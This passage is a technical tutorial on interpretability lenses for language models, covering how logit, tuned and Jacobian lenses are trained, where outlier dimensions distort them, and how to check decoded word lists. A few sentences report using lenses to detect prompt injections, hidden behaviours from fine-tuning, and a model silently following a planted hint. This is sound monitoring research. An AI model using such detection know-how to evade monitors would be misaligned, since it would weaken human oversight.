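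Finally, a researcher can compare the reading with the average reading over several thousand ordinary tokens at the same layer. For example, the lens might give "the" a probability of 20%, compared with 18% on average, and "harbour" 2%, compared with 0.01% on average. Although "the" ranks first, "harbour" is 200 times as probable as usual and is far more informative about this text. Dividing by the average removes most of a push that is the same at every token. It doesn't undo the flattening from the normalization divisor, and it can exaggerate tiny differences between very rare words, so it helps to set a minimum probability.

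The average should come from real text. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a related test that compares a direction with random ones drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states. When outlier dimensions dominate that covariance, nearly every random direction gives a typical result. The test then loses its power to distinguish directions, but it produces no obvious error.

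If the logit lens still gives implausible words at an ordinary token after clipping, and the outlier dimensions contribute little to those words' logits, the outlier dimensions are probably not the cause. In an early or middle layer, the most likely cause is representational drift, which changing a few coordinates will not correct.

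## Training a tuned lens and judging its output

The tuned lens applies a trained map to an intermediate hidden state before the model's final normalization. The map can shift, rescale and rotate the hidden state, so it can correct for both outlier dimensions and representational drift. But as with probes, the trained map can produce good predictions that the layer itself hasn't computed.

### A bias, then a matrix

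Belrose and colleagues built the method in two steps. The logit lens acts as if the remaining layers added nothing. They began by replacing that nothing with a learned constant vector for each layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

If the later layers always lower a coordinate by 99, $b_\ell$ can do the same. A constant doesn't help when the later layers correct a coordinate by different amounts at different tokens, or when they move information to other coordinates. The full method therefore adds a matrix:

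$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The pair $(A_\ell,b_\ell)$ is the layer's translator.

A hidden state with two coordinates shows what each part does. The first coordinate is 1 when the next word is "cat" and −1 when it is "dog". The second is an outlier that varies between 80 and 120 in this layer but is always 1 in the last layer. After RMSNorm with gains of 1, the lead of "cat" over "dog" is six times the first coordinate minus the second. In the last layer, "cat" therefore leads by 5 in the first case and trails by 7 in the second. The bias-only lens uses $b=(0,-99)$, and the full translator uses

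$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Hidden state | Lead of "cat" in the last layer | Logit lens | Bias only | Matrix and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 80) | 5 | −1.31 | 1.86 | 5 |
| (1, 100) | 5 | −1.33 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 120) | 5 | −1.34 | −1.01 | 5 |
| (−1, 80) | −7 | −1.52 | 0.97 | −7 |

The logit lens always predicts "dog". The bias alone gives the exact answer when the outlier is at its average of 100, but gives the wrong word in the last two rows. The matrix removes the outlier completely, and the bias restores the value of 1 that the unembedding matrix normally receives. The off-diagonal entries of $A$ let the translator correct drift. If the later layers also moved the cat–dog signal to another coordinate, these entries could move it there too.

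### One map for ordinary tokens and sinks

A translator applies the same $A$ and $b$ to every token. This is a problem if a coordinate spikes at sink tokens and also carries useful information at ordinary ones. Suppose it is 1 or −1 at ordinary tokens and keeps those values in the last layer, but at the first token it is 2,000 in this layer and 1 in the last. Ordinary tokens need a multiplier of 1 and no offset, which leaves 2,000 at the first token. A multiplier of 0.0005 gives the right value there but shrinks the ordinary values to ±0.0005. An affine map of this coordinate is a straight line, so it can't fit all three values.

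The conflict may be milder in a real model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spiking coordinates stay in nearly fixed ratios to one another, so a spike lies along roughly one direction. A translator can discard one direction out of 4,096 and lose little, unless ordinary tokens carry important information along that direction.

It is hard to tell from the average loss which compromise the training reached. Belrose and colleagues split their text into chunks of 2,048 tokens, so first tokens made up only 0.05% of the data. A lens could fail on every first token and still have a very low average loss.

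### The training recipe

The translator learns to imitate the model's own output, so it needs no labels. Training minimizes the same KL divergence that measured the logit lens's bias, now computed for each token and then averaged. Here $p$ is the model's final distribution for the token and $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. With the true next word as the target, the translator could gain by learning facts about text that the model doesn't know. With the model's own distribution as the target, it can't. Belrose and colleagues used these settings:

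| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The identity, so the lens begins as the logit lens |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of each previous step |
| Learning rate | 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last block, with linear decay over 250 steps |
| Batch | $2^{18}$ (262,144) tokens per step |
| Gradient clipping | Norm of 1 |
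| Weight decay | $10^{-3}$ |

Training used 65.5 million tokens in total. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, each translator has about 16.8 million parameters. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead took more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

If the code stored $A$ itself, weight decay would push the translator towards erasing the hidden state, and the reading would increasingly depend on $b$ alone. The tuned-lens library avoids this by storing the difference from the identity. An update to the published lens files, levmckinney's *Reorginize lenses*, includes a copy of the library's older lens class, which starts with $W=0$ and computes

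$$h+Wh+b.$$

According to a comment in the code, this differs from the formula in the paper and makes weight decay pull the map towards the identity.

The choice strongly affects directions that the training text barely constrains. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, follows the same recipe with a momentum of 0.9. At that momentum and the original learning rate, weight decay alone would shrink an entry of a directly stored $A$ to about 29% of its starting value in 250 steps. In the library's version, an unconstrained direction passes through unchanged, as in the logit lens. This default is sensible for content, but it also keeps an outlier in the reading unless removing it improves predictions on the training text.

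Weight decay may also affect how the translator removes an outlier. If the decay applies to the bias $b$ as well as to $W$, using $b$ to cancel a value of 100 adds $\tfrac12\times10^{-3}\times100^2=5$ to the penalized loss, while removing the same coordinate by setting one diagonal entry of $W$ to −1 adds only 0.0005.

### Bias, perplexity and transfer between layers

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. In BLOOM-560M, this was true whether or not the lens kept the model's last block. The tuned lens also gave readable predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens failed, and it was much less biased towards particular words.

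Low bias is weaker evidence than low perplexity, because training nearly guarantees low bias. If the lens could add a separate trainable constant to each vocabulary token's logit, the average of $q_\ell(v)$ would equal the average of $p(v)$ for every token at the lowest loss. This is how the team defines an unbiased lens. The real $b$ has fewer constants and acts before the normalization, so the equality is only approximate. A lens could also be unbiased while making the same prediction for every text. Perplexity is a better test because it depends on the prediction at each position.

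The team also applied each translator to layers it wasn't trained on. The transfer penalty is how much the cross-entropy loss rises compared with the translator's loss on its own layer. In Pythia-12B, penalties were low between nearby layers and tended to be lower when the layers' covariance matrices were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that translators correct representational drift. Some of the correlation may reflect the distance between layers, since layers that are far apart tend to have both dissimilar covariances and high penalties.

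Transfer penalties were higher when a translator trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. One possible but untested explanation is that the outlier acts as an extra bias for the translator. If a coordinate is always near 100, a weight of 0.05 on it adds about 5 to another coordinate at every token, and that 5 disappears in a layer without the outlier. A translator trained without outliers would not have this dependence.

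### Does the lens use what the model uses?

Causal basis extraction compares the directions that matter to the lens with those that matter to the model. For a direction $v$, let $r(h,v)$ be the hidden state with its component along $v$ set to the average over the dataset. The influence of $v$ on the lens $f$ is the expected change in its output,

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

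The method finds the direction with the largest influence on the lens's output, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions in the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction with a large influence on the lens had little influence on the model.

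This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on features the model ignores. It is less informative about outlier dimensions, because replacing a high-variance coordinate with its average changes the hidden state a lot and so tends to affect the outputs of both the lens and the model.

Another experiment tested whether changing a hidden state affected the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia-160M, the team replaced the part of a hidden state that lay in the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. At every layer, the change in the model's output distribution was somewhat more similar to the change in the tuned lens's distribution than to the change in the logit lens's.

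In Pythia-12B, the sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers can also be used to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to hijack the model. The better of two detectors had an AUROC of about 1.00 on five of nine tasks. On film-review sentiment, the best logit-lens detector reached only 0.78. However, a baseline that used the middle layer's hidden states directly also reached 1.00 on all five tasks, so decoding them into words wasn't necessary.

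### Readings that skip to the answer

The library's documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, describes the output as "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations", but the model may not have computed that prediction by that layer. Suppose a hidden state contains the features "France" and "capital", and a later layer looks up "Paris". The two features often precede "Paris" in the training text, so $A$ can learn to raise the logits of words related to France for one and of the names of capitals for the other. "Paris" gets both increases, so the lens shows it before the later layer has looked it up.

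*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a tuned lens skipping intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, though "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers. The Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives instead of a trained predictor, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

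The team then assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate word that didn't appear in the input and wasn't the model's next token. They checked whether the word appeared near the top of each lens's list at any layer. The tuned lens found fewer of these words than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. It found almost none in two sets where the next token was a period or a newline, which are especially hard for a lens trained to show the next token. Yet at every depth it was the best of the three at predicting the model's final distribution, which is what it was trained to do, so poor training can't explain the missing words.

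The causal tests don't resolve this objection. In the "Paris" example, the model and the lens both depend on the "France" feature, so erasing it would change both outputs. Using the model's distribution as the target stops the translator from learning facts that the model lacks, but not from learning a step that a later layer performs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats the criticism that the objective is correlational rather than causal, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes what a model is likely to predict from what it is computing. A tuned lens is suited to measuring how early the output can be predicted, but an answer that appears at layer 10 is weak evidence that the model has computed it by then.

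The tuned lens can also miss information. Suppose two features can each be 1 or −1, and the next word depends on their product. A later feed-forward block may compute that product, but no weighted sum of the two features can. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses for Pythia, Qwen and Gemma models and compared linear with nonlinear detection of concepts. The tuned lens detected concepts at earlier layers than the logit lens, but a gap between linear and nonlinear detection remained.

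### Common words supplied by the bias

If a layer contains nothing that helps the translator, the translator can do no better than output the model's average distribution at every position, because that average is the constant $q$ that minimizes the expected KL divergence. Its top word is the same for every text and is usually a very common one.

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens read for the same vocabulary token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's learned bias, the two lenses gave nearly identical distributions. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came almost entirely from that bias, which is a vector that doesn't depend on the text.

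Early tuned-lens readings are hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues applied published tuned lenses to Pythia-6.9B and three other models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of the early predictions that were among these ten tokens changed by the last layer. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in more context.

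A translator with little information to use would produce a similar pattern. If its output did not depend on the text, it would rank a very common token first at every position. The logit lens also gave frequent words too little probability in the early layers of the same model, so the translator must contribute to their dominance in the tuned lens's output.

To test whether the training objective makes common tokens dominate the lens's output at early layers, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with a thousand times less weight on those tokens. They still dominated. This makes it less likely that the objective alone is responsible, but it doesn't show whether the tokens come from the hidden state or from the lens's bias $b$. Decoding the early layers with a bias-only lens would help separate the two.

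The evidence for the middle layers is better, and it comes from a test that doesn't depend on the lens's training loss. The same team took hidden states from a sentiment task and inserted them into Pythia-6.9B while it was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the states were inserted at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted at a later one. The change occurred close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

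### Tests on newer models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained affine lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 226 million tokens, more than three times as many as the original recipe. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the lens's top word at layer 1 matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions. The logit lens recovered almost none of these predictions until the last layers. Lombardo et al. conclude that predictive information is present from the earliest layers but isn't aligned with the unembedding matrix.

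Some of that 20% may come from the current token alone. At layer 1, the hidden state still strongly reflects the token just read, and an affine map can learn which words usually follow it. For example, it can learn to predict "States" after "United" without using later layers. The tuned-lens library can also train a translator for the input embeddings, which contain no context. Any accuracy above that translator's would have to come from the transformer blocks.

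Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced the size of the translator so that they could train 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Their map is

$$A=I+\frac{\alpha}{r}BC,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $C$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. This limits the correction to $r$ directions. They compared several values of $r$ in GPT-2 small.

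| Translator | Share of full weights | Average KL divergence from the model | Same top word as the full-rank lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |
| $r=8$ | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
| $r=64$ | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| $r=128$ | 33.3% | 0.574 | 74.6% |
| $r=384$ | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |

Shrinking one coordinate is a rank-one correction, so a translator with $r=8$ can remove several outliers. But the divergence kept falling as the rank rose far above 8, which suggests that the lens has to correct more than a handful of coordinates, though Pettyjohn and colleagues didn't examine the outliers directly.

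As the last row shows, the full-rank lens and the one with $r=384$ disagree on the top word at about a fifth of positions, even though they match the model almost equally well. In the early layers, where agreement was lowest for smaller translators, the top word may depend heavily on how the lens was trained.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a translator that can only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it can remove outliers but can't correct a rotation. The translator slightly reduced how often the expected word appeared among the top ten in the two Llama and two Mistral models tested. The study trained it on squared error between hidden states, which doesn't directly reward better word predictions. Still, the result gives no sign that correcting coordinates one at a time would repair the readings.

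*Jump to Conclusions* (2023), an earlier method, also fits linear maps between layers by regression. Ordinary least squares fits each target coordinate separately, so an outlier in the later layer doesn't affect the fit for the others. But it penalizes errors by their size, whether or not they change the predicted words, while KL training penalizes only errors that affect the output distribution.

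The tuned lens helps less when the goal isn't to predict the next token. *LatentLens* used it to read image patches inside language models. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language and image model and fell for the other three. In an exploratory test with 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant effect on its results from replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used a tuned lens to check which attention heads in Gemma-3-27B retrieve information from the context. The highest-scoring heads were still in the late layers.

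The correction can even be harmful when choosing a layer for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a steering vector. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or close to it for four of five concept families, compared with only one for the tuned lens. For analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens gave only 8% of the best layer's effect. This is probably because the model decodes the added vector with its own final normalization and unembedding matrix, without a learned translator.

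### Training and checking a lens

The training text should resemble the text on which the lens will be used. A translator trained only on encyclopedia articles gets little training on hidden states from code or conversations. *Training and evaluating lenses*, the library's tutorial, trains on the validation part of the Pile, a large text collection, and evaluates on the test part. The original 65.5 million tokens are a reasonable start. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used 100 million, and its Pythia lens agreed closely with the published one.

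Sink tokens should stay in the model's input but not count in the loss. The norm filter from the section on choosing tokens can identify them. Leaving them out of the loss prevents a few extreme vectors from influencing the translator, but the lens then shouldn't be used at those positions. If sink tokens matter to the study, it's better to train a separate translator for them, or at least report their KL divergence separately. No published experiment seems to have compared lenses trained with and without sink tokens.

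A bias-only lens is the most useful baseline. It should be trained separately, because the bias in a full translator was fitted to work with $A$. Suppose the KL divergence from the model is 6 bits for the logit lens, 2.5 for the bias-only lens and 2 for the full translator. A constant shift accounts for 3.5 of the 4 bits gained. If the bias-only lens also gives the same top word as the full translator, there is no reason to attribute that word to the matrix.

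As with the logit lens, comparing each reading with the average reading at the same layer also helps. For words that stand out from the average, a second translator trained on different text shows which readings are stable, and the input-embedding translator shows which ones could come from the current token alone.

None of these checks can rule out skipping. A more direct test is to use prompts with a known intermediate step, like the "Mars" example, and check for the intermediate word both at the top rank and below it. If the final answer appears early and the intermediate word never appears, the lens is unsuitable for tracing the steps.

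Translators trained on a base model often also work on its fine-tuned versions. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and used its translators with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B. On general web text, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations the difference wasn't significant. This result covers one pair of models from 2023, and heavier fine-tuning may change the hidden states more.

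Two recent papers that use the Jacobian lens handle the same problem differently. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fits the lens on the original model and combines it with the fine-tuned model's unembedding matrix, so the last-layer reading is exactly the fine-tuned model's output. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refits the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the published lens was fitted on the base model.

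One can check an old tuned lens on a fine-tuned model with little compute by retraining the translators at only three or four layers and comparing their KL divergence with that of the old ones on held-out text. The outlier dimensions need a separate check because they can change during fine-tuning. If a coordinate is no longer large, a bias that used to cancel it will create a new outlier of the opposite sign.

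## Using the Jacobian lens and checking decoded word lists

A tuned lens can decode the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps, because it is trained to use any signal that predicts the output. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces that training with a measurement of how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the model's final hidden states.

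### Averaging derivatives

A small change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers. It alters the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian matrix $\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ lists these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final state per unit of change in coordinate $k$ of the earlier one. The lens averages this matrix over positions and prompts,

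$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and decodes a hidden state as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues computed $J_\ell$ by averaging over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. Each sequence requires one backward pass per coordinate of the final state. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens averaged over ten sequences found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. The default version measures effects on the penultimate layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the word lists.

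The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sums over the later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which act as attention sinks. Summing hardly matters because, for prompts of equal length, it multiplies the average over all pairs of positions by a constant, which the final normalization removes. Skipping positions, however, can change the matrix.

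### Effects versus predictions

Suppose a feature $x$ is 1 in texts about France and −1 in other texts. A later block outputs 1 whenever $x$ is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, and that output raises or lowers the logit of "Paris". Across texts, $x$ predicts the output perfectly, so a least-squares map has a slope of 1 and shows "Paris" before the block has run. But a small change to $x$ at either value doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens doesn't show "Paris" that early.

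Neel Nanda (2026) gives the same explanation in general terms in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. An infinitesimal change is too small to set off further processing, so the derivative mostly passes on what the hidden state already contains. The example also shows that the lens can miss a feature that acts only through such a switch, because that feature has no average effect.

The Jacobian lens found the intermediate word more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts where that word was known, although the margin was modest on two. Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the running model. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other two lenses' directions.

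The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Its KL divergence from the model's output was higher than the logit lens's through most of the network. A next-token score is therefore a poor way to judge it.

### Where an outlier can enter

If $f$ is the computation that the remaining layers perform and $\mu$ is the average hidden state, then for states near $\mu$,

$$f(h)\approx f(\mu)+J(h-\mu).$$

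The Jacobian lens decodes only $Jh$, so it leaves out the constant $f(\mu)-J\mu$. Whether it removes an outlier depends on how the later layers remove it. In the two-coordinate "cat" and "dog" example used for the tuned lens, the outlier averages 100 at this layer and should end at 1. If the later layers always subtract 99, the outlier's derivative is 1, $J$ is the identity, and the lens wrongly shows "dog", as the logit lens does. If they always set the coordinate to 1, the derivative is 0 and the outlier disappears from the reading.

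The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B probably resemble the first case. The late block that cancels them reads a normalized hidden state, which hardly changes when the spike grows a little. The block should then write nearly the same correction, so the extra amount remains in the final hidden state. The derivative would be close to 1, and the lens would keep most of the 2,557 at the first token.

An outlier can also distort the lens's output by amplifying errors in $J$, because it multiplies every error in its column. Suppose that averaging over too few prompts leaves an error of about 0.01 in each entry. An outlier of 1,000 then adds an error of about 10 to each coordinate of $Jh$, while 4,095 ordinary coordinates of size 1 together add about 0.6.

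The average also mixes sinks with ordinary positions, whose derivatives can differ greatly. In the layers before a massive activation appears, its eventual size depends roughly on the square of the input $s\cdot\tilde h$, so raising that input by 1% raises an activation of 2,557 by about 51. A single first token could dominate the average in those layers. Once the massive activation is present, normalization divides by a large number, so a change at that token has little effect on later blocks.

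Researchers have tested only the choice of positions, and the results conflict. Gurnee and colleagues found that derivatives were sometimes heavy-tailed, but excluding the first several tokens did not meaningfully improve results in Sonnet 4.5. Skipping early positions made a large difference in GPT-2. No published experiment seems to have measured how much an outlier in $h$ itself distorts the reading, for example by clipping it before multiplying by $J$.

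### What the average derivative represents

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the lens to ordinary regression. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, and $f$ is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the matrix of the best least-squares map from $h$ to $f(h)$. Here $f(h)$ is the average of the present and later final states. For other distributions, the least-squares matrix minus the average derivative equals

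$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big],$$

where $r(h)$ measures how far the slope of the log density departs from the Gaussian one at $h$. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from this gap and from the curvature of $f$ shrank as the layer being read approached the final one.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that heavy-tailed outlier features and massive activations make hidden states far from Gaussian. They are right that the average derivative therefore doesn't equal the least-squares slope, but this undermines the regression account more than the lens. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at 999 of 1,000 tokens and reaches the final layer unchanged. At the remaining token it is 1,000, and the later layers set it to 1 regardless of its exact value. The average derivative is 0.999,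 which is nearly right for the ordinary tokens, whereas the least-squares slope is about 0.002. At the outlier token, however, the average derivative predicts 999 when the correct value is 1.

Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average matrix need not resemble any of the matrices it averages. In four open models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. They show that a direction's strength in the lens is the product of three quantities: the average size of its effect, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. A direction with an effect of size 10 and consistencies of 0.9 and 0.05 therefore has a strength of 0.45, lower than the 1.62 of a direction with an effect of size 2 and two consistencies of 0.9.

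This product doesn't depend on the variance of the hidden states along a direction, so high variance alone gives an outlier dimension no advantage. The dimension does have an advantage when $J$ multiplies a hidden state in which that dimension has a large value.

### Changing the average

Yan and colleagues measured the energy of each pair of positions, defined as the squared size of its Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of pairs held most of the energy. Many of these pairs linked a token to its own final state or to that of a nearby token. Others involved positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. They interpret these positions as holding important concepts. Attention sinks also influence many later positions, so energy alone can't distinguish them from positions that hold important concepts.

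They then rebuilt the lens from only the highest-energy pairs, using the same 200 examples each time. The table shows the average number of cells (combinations of layer and position) in which the expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words.

| Pairs kept | Average over six tasks | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Top 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 |
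| Top 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the average by about 18%, although multi-step questions didn't benefit. The measure doesn't penalize a lens for showing the same concept on unrelated prompts. A control with mismatched concepts would show whether the filtered lens is more accurate or merely more repetitive.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* described in November 2026, groups hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then combines the eight matrices using weights, which can be negative, chosen so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps on labelled tasks. Clustering might separate sinks from ordinary tokens, because their hidden states are very different. But the lens still applies the same combined matrix to every token, and fitting the weights to labelled answers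 makes it less independent of training targets than the original method.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* used these lenses to decode changes in a model's weights and look for hidden behaviours. Compared with the logit lens, the J++-lens improved the rank of a word naming the behaviour in all 12 settings. The plain Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the rank after the layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Those tokens could come from outlier coordinates in $J$ or in the decoded directions, but they can't come from an outlier in a hidden state, since the method decoded weight differences.

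*R-Lens*, a post from August 2026, changes the derivatives instead of the weighting. It mainly holds the normalization's divisor constant and simplifies the derivative of the feed-forward block. Its lens showed far fewer unrelated tokens in early layers. At the word "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4, versus layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. The new lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in a model with 284 billion parameters.

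This improvement probably doesn't come from removing outliers, because holding the divisor constant should pass more of an outlier into the blocks. For example, if one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 have size 1, multiplying the outlier by the derivative of its normalized value gives about 64 when the divisor is held constant, which is the outlier's true normalized value. The ordinary derivative gives only about 0.3, because a larger outlier also raises the divisor. *R-Lens* made its changes together, so the results don't show which helped.

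### The GPT-2 test and larger models

A small, informal replication on GPT-2 gave a much less favourable result. It scored each lens on 60 held-out prompts by how highly the lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next word. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

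Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens weakest on scores like next-token rank, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions further ahead, where its averaging over later positions should have helped. The replication didn't test whether the Jacobian lens could find intermediate concepts.

Skipping early positions when building the lens improved its median rank in the early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. It still did worse than the method it was compared with at every layer. The improvement from skipping 16 positions is consistent with a sink at the first token distorting the average. The further improvement from skipping 32 must come from other early positions, because the first token was already excluded.

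Another variant kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$ and set the rest to zero. This lens appeared to perform better at 7 of 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top words across all 60 prompts, and its top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of the three outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel identified in GPT-2. The lens scored well because common tokens are often a reasonable guess, whatever the text.

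Small size alone probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 result. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports results from a model with 0.8 billion parameters on a French prompt about the season after summer. In middle layers, the concepts "season" and "summer" ranked near first or second with the Jacobian lens, but 999th or lower with the logit lens. This is only one prompt, however.

Larger models provide better evidence. Nanda's team reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen3.6-27B with 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens because of their high norms. A rough trial with four prompts on a 397-billion-parameter model, which took about an hour on eight GPUs, also seemed to work. Nanda expects false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

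### Checking a decoded word list

One simple check is to count the distinct top words a lens gives across unrelated prompts and compare that with the number the model itself predicts on the same prompts. If the model predicts 45 different words on 60 prompts and the lens shows nine, the lens is mostly giving the same reading regardless of the prompt. The thresholded GPT-2 lens would have failed this check. It also helps to count how often each word recurs across layers, since the unrelated tokens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* would stand out in that count.

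A varied list can still favour common words. To test for this, a researcher can average each token's logit over many positions and correlate the averages with log frequency. Some correlation is normal because the model predicts common words more often, so the result should be compared with the correlation at the final layer. The replication found that, in GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with log frequency. Removing them changed the median rank of the model's top word at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the lenses' success in ranking that word at the earliest layer therefore came from favouring common words.

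Comparing a particular word with others of similar frequency is more informative. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) measures how far a concept's log-probability exceeds that of such control words. It also shows that percentile ranks can hide differences near the top. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the percentile ranks of the first and 25th tokens differ by only 0.0001. A logarithmic rank separates them clearly.

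The prompt can bias a comparison too. In Mazaheri's experiments, printing the correct label in one condition but not in the other inflated the main effect by 26%. Choosing the layer after seeing the decoded words creates a similar risk. *U-Space* (2026) avoids it by always reading at two thirds of the model's depth (for example, layer 40 of 60).

As with the logit lens, it helps to divide by the average reading. With the Jacobian lens, a researcher can instead restore the missing constant before normalization:

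$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\bar h_{\mathrm{final}}+J_\ell(h_\ell-\bar h_\ell)\big).$$

The bars mark averages over ordinary tokens, with $\bar h_{\mathrm{final}}$ taken at the layer whose derivatives the lens uses. In the two-coordinate example where the later layers subtract 99, this formula turns (1, 100) into (1, 1), and the lens correctly shows "cat". The correction removes the outlier's average before it can inflate the divisor, which can't be done by dividing the probabilities afterwards. It follows from the first-order formula but still needs an experimental test.

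If the decoded words are meant to reveal something the text doesn't, a text-only baseline is also necessary. In a comment on Nanda's review, one reader describes using the lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B silently followed a planted hint. The lens's AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts, and the difference didn't meet the margin set in advance.

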